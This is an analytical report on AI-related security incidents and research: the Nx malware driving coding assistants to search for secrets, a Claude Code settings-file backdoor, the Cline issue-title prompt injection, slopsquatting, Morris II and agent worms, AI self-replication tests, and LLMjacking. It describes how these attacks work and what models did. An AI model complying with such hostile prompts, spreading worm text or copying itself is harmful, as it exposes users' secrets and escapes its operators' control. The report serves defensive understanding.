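Nx helps programmers build and test JavaScript projects. It was downloaded 4.6 million times a week, according to *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025).

*S1ngularity*, the Nx team's own account (Strumpflohner, 2025), traces the attack to an ordinary programming mistake in a workflow, a script that GitHub runs automatically when something happens in a project. The workflow checked the titles of proposed code changes, which anyone can submit. It passed each title to the command line without cleaning it, so when the attacker wrote commands into a title, GitHub's machine ran them.

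The workflow also had permission to change the project, because the team still used an old default setting, which GitHub tightened for new projects in 2023. The attacker used this permission to start the workflow that publishes Nx, with a malicious script in place of the normal one. That script sent the attacker the team's npm token, a secret string that lets its holder publish new versions of Nx.

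McCarty (2025), in *Analysing the AI used in the Nx Attack*, counted 19 malicious versions of eight packages, which the attacker published within about two hours on the night of 26 August. Genuine Nx releases carry a signed record of their origin. These versions had none, but npm lets people install packages without one. The malicious versions were available for four hours according to Strumpflohner, and for just over five according to Kurmi (2025) of the security firm StepSecurity.

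### What the malware asked the assistants to do

Each malicious version ran a script on installation. The script used ordinary code to collect the victim's GitHub and npm tokens and their environment variables, settings that often contain passwords. It then looked for Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, and started any it found with permission prompts turned off. It prompted the assistant to list certain files, then copied the listed files.

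The malware uploaded everything it had stolen to a new public repository under the victim's own GitHub account, where anyone could download it. *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, a study by the cloud security firm Wiz, argues that the attacker did this to avoid running a server that investigators might trace.

The attacker rewrote the request three times that night. McCarty ran all four versions on an isolated Mac with permission prompts turned off, as in the attack.

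| Request | Looked for | Gemini | Claude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | cryptocurrency wallets and keys | complied every time, listing 37,810 files | refused every time |
| Second | text files in general | found nothing, then about 408,000 files on another run | listed 181,071 files |
| Third | configuration files and other text | failed every time | worked in 2 of 10 runs |
| Fourth | configuration files only | found nothing | listed 89 files |

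McCarty describes the long lists as files with potential credentials, which overstates their value. A list of 181,071 text files includes many ordinary logs and instruction manuals, and the attacker would still have to search them for secrets. Gemini's failures came mostly from a default limit that kept it inside the current folder.

The second request claimed that the search was authorised. Claude accepted this in McCarty's test, but Wiz found that the same wording led to refusals on victims' machines, so one laboratory run doesn't reliably show what happened in the attack. McCarty thinks the attacker did little planning and was testing on live victims. The last three versions appeared within about 45 minutes, which fits that view.

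### What the assistants found

Wiz collected the leaked data of more than a thousand victims. About half had at least one of the three assistants, usually Claude. Some of those assistants had run out of credit or were misconfigured. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests. Gemini refused less often, but its folder limit caused almost a quarter of its runs to fail. In many other cases, the assistant searched only Nx's own folder, and the malware uploaded 14 or 15 harmless Nx files.

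The malware used an assistant to obtain files from 225 people, less than a quarter of the sample. The files, about 20,000 in total, contained fewer than 100 different working secrets, mostly keys for AI services and cloud platforms. Wiz found no successful theft of cryptocurrency data, the target of the first request.

The whole attack exposed more than 2,000 working secrets from over 1,700 people. Even allowing for victims outside Wiz's sample, the assistants probably found less than a tenth of those secrets. The worst damage came from the GitHub tokens that ordinary code had collected. Almost 90% of them still worked more than a day after GitHub had removed the public repositories. The attacker used such tokens to make more than 6,700 private repositories from at least 480 accounts public, and Wiz found thousands of working credentials in those repositories.

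An ordinary script would probably have done the search better. The first request listed the file names to look for, and a few lines of code could have matched them on every machine, whether or not it had an assistant. Docker, which makes software for isolating programs, wrote that the agent did the searching because it was good at it, but Wiz's figures don't support that. The attacker may instead have hoped to avoid detection, which Wiz says a novel method might do. That benefit is also doubtful, because an AI scanner from Socket, Gooding and colleagues' firm, flagged the malware.

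QUIETVAULT, listed in the disputed November 2025 report by Google Threat Intelligence Group, is very probably the Nx malware, although its entry does not mention Nx. Both are written in JavaScript, steal GitHub and npm tokens, use AI tools on the victim's machine to look for more secrets, and publish the results in a public GitHub repository. The Nx victims support Google's classification of QUIETVAULT as seen in real operations, but the AI component was a minor and unreliable part of the theft.

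### MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE and the settings file

A year later, Google reported that a suspected North Korean group it calls MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE had used an assistant without prompting it. Bureau of AI's *Suspected North Korean hackers rigged victims' Anthropic Claude Code* (2026) gives the group's other names, UNC1069 and MASAN. Google had already reported in 2025 that the group, which it then called UNC1069, used Gemini to research where cryptocurrency wallet programs keep their data.

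The 2026 intrusions hit cryptocurrency firms in North America and Europe. According to EconoTimes' *Suspected North Korean Group Turned Claude Code Settings Into Malware Route* (2026), the group used fake recruiter profiles to lure employees to imitation video-call services, where they ran a malicious script presented as a technical fix. Google thinks language models probably wrote some of the code that this script launched. The intruders then got into the firms' internal code repositories and changed a settings file for Claude Code. When a programmer next started Claude Code in a copy of the repository, it downloaded a backdoor called SOMBERMEME.

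The group did not need a software flaw for this last step. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Backdoor über die Claude-Code-Konfiguration* that Claude Code's settings can include commands that run automatically at certain moments, such as the start of a session. According to its documentation, Anthropic expects teams to keep the settings file in the repository so that everyone has the same configuration. Anyone who can change the repository can therefore add a command that runs on colleagues' machines. Google did not say which kind of automatic command the group used, or publish technical details that would let other firms recognise SOMBERMEME.

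*North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware* (Reddy, 2026) reports that Google considers the campaign an evolution in North Korea's use of generative AI as a weapon. That fairly describes the recruiters' AI-generated photographs, but no language model took part in fetching SOMBERMEME, because Claude Code was following its configuration file.

Code editors have the same weakness, and North Korean groups were already exploiting it on a larger scale. Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korean Hackers Use Fake Coding Tasks to Steal Crypto* describes how a probably North Korean group sent more than 250 emails to people at almost 100 organisations in April and May 2026. The emails linked to fake coding assignments with a hidden task file that ran when the victim opened the folder. VS Code first asked whether to trust the folder, but Cursor ran the file without asking. In March,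 Trend Micro counted more than 500 malicious VS Code task files in a similar campaign.

MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE's version has an advantage over a fake assignment because the hostile file sits in the company's own repository, where staff have good reason to trust it. Other attackers have tried to bring such files in from outside. SafeDep's *Malicious npm Packages Backdoor Claude Code Sessions* found five npm packages with a 4.5 MB program called "settings" in the folder that normally holds Claude Code's configuration. npm ran the program during installation.

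### A bug report that reached Cline's release process

In December 2025, the developers of Cline, another coding assistant, set up a workflow in which Claude read new GitHub issues. These are public bug reports and requests that anyone with a GitHub account can post. According to Cline, any user could trigger the workflow, and Claude could run commands while handling the issue. The workflow put each issue's title directly into Claude's prompt. Khan showed in *Clinejection* that a title containing instructions could make Claude install software chosen by a stranger.

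This workflow had no permission to change Cline's code, but it shared a cache (files GitHub stores to save time) with the workflow that published new versions. The Hacker News (2026) describes how an attacker could push the legitimate files out of the cache and replace them. The release workflow would then load the attacker's files while it had access to the publishing credentials.

Someone appears to have done this. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* identifies a public issue whose title the attacker had copied from Khan's published test. On 17 February 2026, an unknown person used a Cline npm token to publish version 2.3.0, which installed the open-source assistant OpenClaw without asking the user. According to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*, the version was available for about eight hours.

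LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) bases its figure on roughly 4,000 downloads, so it probably overstates the number of machines. Cline says no malicious code reached any user. OpenClaw is a legitimate program, but it is an agent with full access to the computer, and these users had not chosen to install it.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says that the attacker "reportedly" used the planted instructions. The copied title and the later misuse of a publishing token make this the most likely explanation. The issue and the tampered release were both public, so the incident is much better evidence of a real prompt injection attack than the story from Check Point's Adrien Merveille about an agent that stopped recording an intruder's activity.

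The Cline and Nx attacks both started with a title written by a stranger. Nx's workflow passed the title to the command line, a mistake programmers know how to correct, while Cline's passed it to a model, a weakness that has no complete fix. Without an AI agent, the title of the Cline issue would have been harmless. Cline could still have limited the damage by not letting Claude run commands while sorting strangers' bug reports, a task that rarely requires them.

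### What the makers changed

Both projects stopped relying on a stored, long-lived npm token that could be stolen. Particle.news' *Cline CLI npm Token Compromise Pushed Tainted Release That Installed OpenClaw* reports that Cline revoked the token, released a clean version and moved to a system in which npm checks that a release comes from the project's own workflow. Nx moved to the same system. That check might not have stopped the Nx attacker, who had run the publishing workflow with their own script, so Nx also requires a person to approve each release with a second factor and no longer runs workflows for outside contributors without approval.

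Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* reports that on 29 October 2026 an attacker replaced the Claude Code extension on Cursor's marketplace with a version that tried to install a backdoor. The tampered version stayed up for about 11 hours and reached at most 5,000 users. The attacker started with a key that Cursor had issued to another company, Fireworks AI, and used it to open a store of past coding sessions. Some of those sessions contained passwords, which the attacker used to get further into Cursor's systems. Cursor took the marketplace offline, replaced its credentials and moved its AI traffic away from Fireworks.

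Anthropic had no flaw to patch in the settings-file attacks or in Darktrace's test, so defending against such attacks is mostly up to its customers. Cornelißen recommends that teams review changes to an assistant's settings as carefully as changes to code, and require approval from named people. Reviewers would probably notice a command that downloads something from an unfamiliar address, unless the intruder has stolen an account that can bypass the review. Darktrace advises keeping credentials short-lived and limiting what they can access. In its test, a standard Claude API key gave access to the memory feature that carried the commands, but an OAuth login did not.

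## Software packages that models invent: slopsquatting

In slopsquatting, an attacker finds a package name that a language model recommends but nobody owns, and registers it. The Nx attacker, by contrast, had to steal a publishing token to put malware under a name that programmers trusted.

Suppose the programmer at the machine-tool maker asks a chatbot how to read the tables in suppliers' PDF files. The chatbot replies with Python code and a command to install a package from PyPI, the public library of Python packages. The package does not exist. The model produced a name that resembles those in its training data and had no live list to check it against. Normally the command fails and the programmer tries something else. But an attacker may have asked a similar question a month earlier, received the same name and noticed that nobody had registered it. If the attacker has since uploaded malware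 under that name, the command installs it.

Anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews a new user's first upload. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the term "slopsquatting", according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026). The term combines "AI slop" with typosquatting, the older trick of registering a likely misspelling of a popular package's name.

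### Lanyado's test packages

Bar Lanyado of the security firm Vulcan Cyber described the attack in June 2023, two years before it was called slopsquatting. For *Can you trust ChatGPT's package recommendations?* (Lanyado, 2023), he put 428 common programming questions to GPT-3.5. For more than 120 of them, the model recommended at least one package that nobody had published. To simulate the rest of the attack, he published a harmless package under one of those names, then asked ChatGPT a similar question as the victim. ChatGPT recommended the package, and when the victim installed it, it sent the computer's name to the attacker. Darktrace's *AI tools open doors for threat actors* drew on this research to warn programmers who copy a model's code wholesale.

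By March 2024 Lanyado had moved to Lasso Security, where he tested the idea on the public. Models often told people to install a Python package called huggingface-cli, so he uploaded an empty one. He also uploaded a package with a meaningless name to estimate how many downloads came from automated scanners. *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* reports more than 30,000 authentic downloads of huggingface-cli in three months. Lanyado also found the install command in one of Alibaba's published README files, which introduce a project to its users.

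It is unclear how many of those downloads were related to AI. The real huggingface-cli command comes with a package named huggingface_hub, so a person who had seen the command could easily guess the wrong package name without help from a model. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* gives a lower count of more than 15,000 and notes that there is no proof the downloads came from AI-generated code. Build systems that reinstall the same packages every day also inflate such counts. The test is good evidence that a plausible, unclaimed name can attract thousands of installations, but weaker evidence that models caused them.

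### Why repetition matters more than the rate

The first large study was *We Have a Package for You!* by Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024). They gave 16 models thousands of programming questions, some from the help site Stack Overflow and some that a model had written from descriptions of popular packages. The models produced 576,000 code samples. The researchers identified the packages each sample needed, partly by asking the model, and checked the names against lists of all packages on PyPI and npm. Of the 2.23 million package names, 19.7% were not on the lists, including 205,474 different invented names.

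That rate is a poor measure of how useful the names are to an attacker. Suppose 1,000 programmers each ask two models the same question. The first model invents a package in 20% of its answers, but the name is different every time. Each of the 200 names is seen by one person, so an attacker who registers a name from an earlier test will probably reach nobody. The second model invents a package in only 5% of its answers, but it is always the same one, so an attacker who registers that name reaches 50 people.

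Spracklen and colleagues took 500 questions that had produced an invented name and asked each one ten more times. In 43% of cases the same name appeared all ten times, and in 39% it never reappeared. An attacker who finds an invented name by asking once therefore has a fair chance of finding one that the model repeats consistently. The test probably overstates the danger somewhat, because the researchers repeated each question word for word, and two programmers rarely phrase a request identically.

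Of the invented names, 81% were each produced by only one of the 16 models. Most were not misspellings of real package names. Among the Python names, only 13.4% were within two characters of a real one, and almost half differed by six or more.

### Measurements on newer models

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) put the same questions to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, all released between October 2025 and March 2026. Churilov checked each package name against the live registries in November 2026. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some of them very small.

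| Study | Models | Invented share of package names |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spracklen and colleagues | 3 commercial models, all from OpenAI | 5.2% |
| Spracklen and colleagues | 13 open models | 21.7% |
| Churilov | 5 leading models of 2025–26 | 3.6–5.0% |
| *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* | 8 models, Python only | 24.7% |

The best models have hardly improved on this measure since 2024, when GPT-4 Turbo scored 3.6%. DeepSeek's open-weight model now does about as well as the commercial ones, but small models run on people's own computers can still do much worse. In the study of eight models, nearly half the packages named by a small Qwen model did not exist.

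These comparisons are approximate because Churilov extracted the package names from the code, while Spracklen's team relied heavily on asking the models for them. The 2024 questions are also public, so newer models may have trained on them, which would make them appear to invent fewer packages than they do.

Researchers sometimes count correct names as invented. Python code often refers to a package by a different name from the one used to install it, and an early version of Churilov's study counted some of these references as inventions. That version reported 127 names that all five models invented, and 104 remained after he corrected this and other errors. These names are the most useful to an attacker, because one registration could reach users of all four companies' models. Churilov estimates that a search of this size costs about $1,160 in model fees.

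### Has anyone used it to spread malware?

Two large npm campaigns are the strongest candidates for slopsquatting. In October 2025 Koi reported a campaign it called PhantomRaven, in which 126 packages stole programmers' npm and GitHub credentials. Koi believed the attacker had chosen names that models tend to invent. Infosecurity Magazine gives a total of 86,434 downloads, an average of fewer than 700 per package, and automated systems must account for some of those. Endor Labs, another security firm, found 88 more packages published between November 2025 and February 2026.

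Endor Labs later added that a known security researcher had allegedly made the packages, but it still calls them malware. That seems right, since the packages collected data from people who had not agreed to take part in a test. If the allegation is true, though, PhantomRaven is poor evidence that criminals use slopsquatting.

The second campaign put almost 800 malicious packages on npm within 48 hours in August 2026. Despite its headline, OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* says only that the package names "appear" to be slopsquatted or randomly generated, and it reports no test of whether any model would suggest them. The firm also suspects that the campaign grew out of an earlier one called Moika, which The Hacker News describes as dependency confusion. In this older type of attack, someone publishes a package with the same name as a company's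 internal one so that the company's tools fetch the wrong copy. The August packages looked like payment software, and the malware contained references to Russian financial firms, which fits dependency confusion at least as well as slopsquatting.

Confirming a case requires showing that models produced the name before the attacker registered it. Churilov recorded 2,282 names that his models invented in April 2026, and by November people had registered 25 of them. One contained malware, and npm removed it. He did not inspect 22 of the others, and defenders also register such names to keep them from attackers. The attacker may have chosen the malware's name for an unrelated reason, and there is no evidence that anyone installed it on a model's advice.

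Churilov's list of names that all five models invented was public by mistake for six months. People registered about 1% of those names, the same share as for names he had never published. The groups were too small to rule out a moderate effect on attackers' interest, but registrations did not surge.

Typosquatting, by contrast, is common, and it overlaps with slopsquatting. More than half of the 104 shared names are one character away from a real package. At least 23 other names that the models suggested had belonged to malware that the registries had since removed. Attackers probably chose many of those names to catch people's typing errors. The models make similar errors, so typosquatters may reach users of AI models without targeting them.

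### Agents that install without asking

In Lanyado's original scenario, a person reads the recommendation and types the install command. They might notice that the package is a week old and has no documentation. A coding agent can write the code, install the package and run the program with the user's access to files and passwords, before the user has looked at any of it.

In January 2026 Charlie Eriksen of the security firm Aikido found agents trying to use react-codeshift, an npm package that had never existed. A model had apparently merged the names of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod. The Hacker News reports that the name had spread to 237 GitHub repositories since October 2025, mostly through skill files that people had copied and translated without checking. Some of the files told agents to install the package. Eriksen registered the name to keep it from attackers, and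 downloads followed, according to Mynavi News' *AIが「存在しないパッケージ」を推薦、20万種類超を確認 新たな攻撃の入口に* (2026).

This suggests that an attacker may not need a model to repeat an invented name. The model may have produced react-codeshift only once, but a skill file gives the same name to every agent that reads it. Kovacs (2026), in *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism*, describes how researchers carried out the full attack, using invented names to run their own code through popular AI assistants.

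Agents may also make fewer such mistakes than chatbots. An agent that tries to install a nonexistent package gets an error and can look for the right one, and an agent with access to a registry can search it first. Churilov tested models without such tools, so his rates may be too high for agents. But once an attacker has registered the name, the installation succeeds and the agent gets no error.

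### What registries and tools check

npm rejects new names that are too similar to existing ones. Root.cz's *Pětina balíčků nabízených AI neexistuje. Útočníci je vytvoří a doplní malwarem* points out that this helps against typosquatting but misses a name that resembles no single package. PyPI has a list of prohibited names and treats some spellings as identical. When Churilov sent it more than 100 invented names, PyPI's security team said that outsiders could register only 41. Reserved prefixes help as well. Lanyado found that many invented names for Microsoft's .NET platform were useless to attackers because they began with a prefix reserved for a company such as Microsoft or Google.

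npm has also stopped running a package's installation scripts automatically without the developer's consent, according to *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA* (Loupia, 2026). The August 2026 packages avoided this obstacle by running their malware when a program loaded them. An agent that installs a package and immediately tests its code would trigger it just as quickly.

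Programmers are usually advised to check that a package exists, but a malicious package would pass that check. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, looked up four names that a recent paper had given as examples of model inventions and found all four on PyPI. One was tabula, which a model may recommend for extracting tables from PDF files. The tabula package on PyPI is harmless, but it formats plain-text tables and was last released in 2012. The programmer would have wanted tabula-py.

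Giving models a selection of real package names before they answer cut the share of invented names from 24.7% to 11.5% in the study of eight models. *PackMonitor* (2026) goes further and prevents a model from writing non-existent names. Both methods depend on a list of real packages, and Spracklen and colleagues object that an attacker's package joins that list as soon as it is published. At present, about 1% of invented names join the list this way within six months, so such methods should still remove most of the risk.

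Spracklen and colleagues retrained a DeepSeek model on the valid answers from their earlier tests, which cut its rate of invented package names from 16.1% to 2.7%. But the share of standard programming tasks it solved fell from 51.4% to 25.3%.

Checking the package's history is more useful. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) describes a coding agent that examines each package's name and the registry's information about it. If a package looks invented, the agent asks the model again at a higher temperature, which makes the output more random, and finally switches to another model. More randomness may break a persistent error, but Spracklen and colleagues found that it also makes models invent more names.

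A company can also restrict its programmers and agents to packages from an approved list. Spracklen and colleagues call this blunt, because someone has to keep the list up to date. But the restriction stops an agent from installing an unapproved package even when the model recommends it and the registry has it.

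## Prompts that copy themselves: Morris II

The invented package name react-codeshift spread because people copied the skill files that mentioned it. Researchers also forecast prompts that would get AI assistants to copy them, so one hostile message could spread from assistant to assistant with no further work by the attacker.

A computer worm is malware that copies itself to new machines and does something harmful on each one. Most worms get in through a software flaw or a careless click, but a prompt could spread through the weakness behind indirect prompt injection. For example, the accountant's assistant might read an email with instructions to repeat the whole email in its next reply. It then includes the text in its answer to a customer, and the customer's assistant reads that answer and repeats the instructions to somebody else.

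### The Morris II experiments

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, built a prompt that copies itself and called it Morris II, after the Morris worm that spread across the early internet in 1988. The prompt combined a jailbreak (text that gets a model to set aside its usual rules) with instructions to repeat the prompt in the model's output and to add private information from the user's other emails.

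The researchers tested Morris II on an email assistant they built from public example code. Like Copilot, the assistant searched the user's stored emails before writing and gave the most relevant ones to the model. The hostile email stayed in that store until a search retrieved it, and it spread only if the model then copied it.

Cohen and colleagues first tested the worm on 50 emails from one researcher's mailbox, where these two requirements worked against each other. When the assistant gave Google's Gemini Pro between 5 and 15 emails, the model copied the prompt and leaked data every time, but the search found the hostile email in only 5–10% of cases. With 35 to 50 emails, the search usually found it, but the model copied the prompt and leaked data at most 30% of the time. The worm spread best between these two ranges, once in every two to five emails received.

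A revised version of the paper used 2,000 real emails from 20 employees of Enron, the bankrupt energy company whose mail became public. Gemini 1.5 Flash received 20 emails at a time. About one in five of its replies contained both the full prompt and some private data. The rate was similar when it expanded a draft the employee had written, and lower when it wrote an email from a subject line alone. The hostile email opened with Wikipedia's first paragraph on Enron, which made it look relevant to searches of Enron mail. A generic greeting worked much less well, so an attacker would gain from tailoring the email to one company.

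The researchers also passed the prompt along chains of 20 employees. It survived more than 90% of the time until about the 11th hop, then fell to 40–80% by the 20th. The test left out the search step by always including the hostile email among those the model read. In a comparison of four models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet copied the prompt almost perfectly, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's success rate was 64% at the last hop.

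The stolen data, which included names, phone numbers and email addresses, went to the user's own correspondents rather than the attacker, because the model wrote the text of each email but the application chose the recipient. Cohen and colleagues therefore describe the aim as embarrassing people, or spreading spam and propaganda. When they had the worm collect only email addresses, the model invented about a quarter of them.

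### How far this applies to real products

Morris II needs an assistant that accepts messages from outside, stores them automatically, uses the stored messages when it writes, and exchanges mail with other copies of the same assistant. Cohen and colleagues thought Copilot and Google's Gemini for Workspace met these conditions, but did not test either, to avoid releasing a worm. EchoLeak later showed that Copilot would retrieve a stranger's email and act on it, but did not show Copilot passing the email's instructions on to another user.

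The one-in-five figure is also a poor guide to what would happen in an office. Each test mailbox held 101 emails, so the model read about a fifth of them every time. A real mailbox may hold tens of thousands, where the hostile email would have to compete with all the others. The tests also assumed that the user sent every draft. Most people would notice a block of strange instructions and a list of private phone numbers in their own reply. An attacker can hide the instructions with invisible characters, but Cohen and colleagues concede that the stolen data would stay visible.

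The peer-reviewed version, Cohen's *Here Comes the AI Worm* (2025), renames the attack RAGworm and reports that each infected client infected 20 new ones within one to three days. That result also comes from the researchers' own email system. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats the work as proof that such a worm is feasible, not as evidence that one is spreading on public email systems.

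Cohen and colleagues also built a defence, the Virtual Donkey, which compares the model's output with the emails it has just read and warns the user if a long passage was copied unchanged. It caught every worm in the main test and raised a false alarm on about one email in 66. They did not test it against an attacker who knew how it worked. It would also miss anything that spreads without exact copying, and in *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) found that one agent can pass a bias to others through messages that do not state it explicitly.

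### The spread condition

An outbreak grows only if each infected assistant infects, on average, more than one new assistant. If each contact has a probability *p* of passing the text on, an infected assistant therefore needs more than 1/*p* contacts (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026, *Mind Viruses*).

Suppose an infected assistant emails 20 people who use a similar assistant, and each email has a 20% chance of infecting the recipient's assistant. On average, the first assistant infects four others (20 × 0.2), those four infect 16, and so on. The table adds three obstacles one after another.

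| Situation | New infections per infected assistant | New infections in the fifth round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| no obstacles | 4 | 1,024 |
| half of the assistants need a person's approval to send, and the person spots the text | 2 | 32 |
| half of the rest run a model that ignores the instructions | 1 | 1 |
| a filter catches 40% of the remaining messages | 0.6 | fewer than 0.1 |

At 0.6, the outbreak dies out after infecting an average of 2.5 assistants, including the first (1 ÷ (1 − 0.6)). None of these defences stops more than half of the infections. Willison's complaint that a filter is worthless if it misses a few attacks applies much less to worms, because a worm has to get through repeatedly to keep spreading, while a thief needs only one email to get through.

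The average can be misleading, though, because a worm could spread through one company and still fail almost everywhere else. Everyone in a company may use the same assistant, with the same model and settings, and write to each other all day.

### Experiments on networks of agents

Later researchers turned from email to agents that message each other. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) credits Lee and Tiwari with the idea of "prompt infection", in which hostile instructions pass between agents in one system. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes a worm that spreads between agents built on different software through files that the agents save and later reload.

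In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked unmodified copies of OpenClaw, the open-source assistant, on a closed network. OpenClaw loads a file of operating rules each time it starts. The hostile message gets the agent to write the worm into that file, so the agent reads it as its own rules from then on and passes it to every agent it meets in a shared chat. Morris II was not loaded at startup, so it could act only when a search retrieved it.

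The attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials with five models. Its success rate was highest, at 82%, when the infected agent recommended a malicious skill. Chains reached up to five hops and weakened mostly where a model had to reproduce the text itself, because models paraphrase. OpenClaw's sandbox stopped the worm completely, but Zhang and colleagues found that none of the public configurations they examined had the effective controls switched on.

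Papadopoulos and colleagues, several of them at Anthropic, had a model rewrite hostile texts over many generations and kept the versions that spread best. They then paired agents for short conversations and wiped the agents' memories between conversations, so the text could persist only in saved files. Some texts planted an advertisement for a cryptocurrency, while others got agents to delete a user's files. Agents that saved the text in their standing instructions infected the next agent 55% of the time, compared with 17% for agents that saved it in an ordinary file. To sustain an outbreak, each infected agent would have to meet about two others in the first case and six in the second.

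Susceptibility varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread the text even when the researchers planted it in its own instructions, and it warned the other agent. By contrast, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most faithful copier in the Morris II tests, although the set-ups differ. Newer models are not always safer, and GPT-5.4 was about as easy to infect as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Agents given other work often focused on it and did not pass the text on.

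Adding a short paragraph to an agent's instructions to warn it about self-spreading ideas made it almost immune to them. The warning held even when the researchers tried to evolve texts that would overcome it, and some warned agents persuaded infected ones to clean up their files. The warning takes little effort to add, but it helps only if the people who run agents include it.

### Worms with a model inside

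Many of the "AI worms" in the news in 2026 were programs that used a language model to decide how to break into computers. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) distinguishes these worms, in which the model is the attacker, from Morris II, in which the model is the worm's environment or target.

That paper, by researchers in Toronto and Cambridge, describes a prototype that runs a free model on the machines it captures. Help Net Security's *Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way through corporate networks* (2026) reports 15 seven-day runs on an isolated network of 33 machines. On average, the worm found 31.3 flaws, gained high-level access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or about 62% of the network. TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt* says that it exploited 73.8% of the network, but that figure matches the 23.1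 machines divided by the 31.3 flaws. Lidovky.cz's *Virus, který přemýšlí*, a column in a Czech newspaper, says that every target had at least one known weakness and no active protection, and that the worm still took days to reach half of the network.

Palisade Research, a security laboratory, had agents hack a remote computer, install a model there and start a working copy of themselves. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that the success rate rose from 6% to 81% in a year. The test machines had weak defences, and the researchers told the agents which ones to attack. Claude and GPT agents can't copy their own models, so they installed Qwen, a free Chinese model.

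In October 2026 Anthropic published tests of whether a model could spread across cheap devices. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that only GLM-5.2 could complete the copying sequence by itself. That model takes up more than a terabyte and ran on a separate server. It installed a much smaller model on eight simulated Android devices, which the researchers had deliberately left open. In another test, 15 real TV boxes together ran a mid-sized model at 0.39 tokens per second, or around 43 minutes for a page of about 750 words.

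AFP's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers expected such a worm to take days to make each copy. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* reports that they thought one might become feasible by the end of the year. The worm would also be easy to notice, because it would have to copy several gigabytes of model data to each device it infected.

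### Has there been an outbreak?

By early December 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed an outbreak of a self-copying prompt, or of a worm with a model inside.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that had tens of thousands of them at its peak, was the best place to look for a self-copying prompt. According to *Prompt Worms*, a post on a site for programmers, a researcher found in January 2026 that anyone could edit any post there, and agents read the posts every few hours. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched Moltbook's activity and found several attempts at self-spreading text but no evidence that any had spread very successfully. Their own texts also failed on a replica of the site, where agents were more suspicious and unrelated posts diluted the message. They got moderate spread, on one Gemini model, only after adding an installation script that overwrote the agent's instructions,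 so the spread depended partly on ordinary code.

The tampered release of Cline had some features of a worm, since a planted prompt very probably led to the release, which installed an AI agent. But users got the release through npm, and the published accounts do not describe the installed agents passing anything on. PROMPTFLUX, malware that depends on Gemini, tries to spread, but with ordinary code.

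In *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm*, security writer Daniel Miessler expects a real outbreak in late 2026 or early 2027, about when he thinks free models will match the best commercial ones of mid-2026. He argues that attackers have been collecting email addresses, web forms and chat accounts that feed into AI systems, and are waiting for more people to connect agents to these inputs. AgentWorm supports his point about agents, because OpenClaw already reads strangers' messages and can change its own instructions. Mike Wilkes, security chief at Aikido, told TechTarget that if defenders have thought of AI worms, attackers are probably building them too.

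Trevor Horwitz, who has the same job at the security firm TrustNet, doubts that a lab worm would do as well in a real company, where systems are inconsistent and security products interfere. He expects attackers to use AI for separate steps such as phishing and choosing exploits, which fits the incidents of 2026 better than a worm does. A criminal who wants money has little use for a worm that sends stolen data to the victim's customers. A provider such as Microsoft can also change its assistant for all users at once. Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak, far too slow for a worm that spreads in days, but it would presumably switch off the affected feature sooner during an attack.

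An email worm would also be hard to miss. It has to send much the same text to many people, and companies that scan email would see it reach one customer after another. The lack of reports is therefore fairly good evidence that there has been no large outbreak in email. It is much weaker evidence that there has been none among agents that exchange messages in private chat channels, where security firms see very little.

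## Stolen access to models: LLMjacking and the LiteLLM compromise

LLMjacking is an easier way for criminals to make money from a company's AI than a self-copying prompt. The criminal steals the company's paid access to a language model and uses it or sells it to others, while the company pays the bill.

### Why access is worth stealing

Suppose the machine-tool maker's web shop uses a model to answer customers' questions. At the end of each month, the provider bills the company for the tokens the model reads and writes. The shop's software identifies itself with an API key, and anyone who copies the key can send requests at the company's expense. Unit 42 notes that many providers don't limit an account's use, because a limit could interrupt a customer's work. The company may learn of the theft only when the bill arrives.

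Attackers who run agents need a lot of tokens. Vapor Panda's agents read about 1.4 billion in a single intrusion, which would cost $1,400 at $1 per million and several times that with a more expensive model.

Stolen access also hides the attacker. Anthropic could ban GTG-1002's accounts, but requests sent with a victim's key seem to come from the victim. Some attackers also use software that pools many accounts behind one address, so the provider sees many people's requests mixed together. Google Threat Intelligence Group found UNC5673, a China-linked group that has targeted governments in South and Southeast Asia, using such software. The pooled accounts may not be stolen, because attackers also sign up for free trials in bulk.

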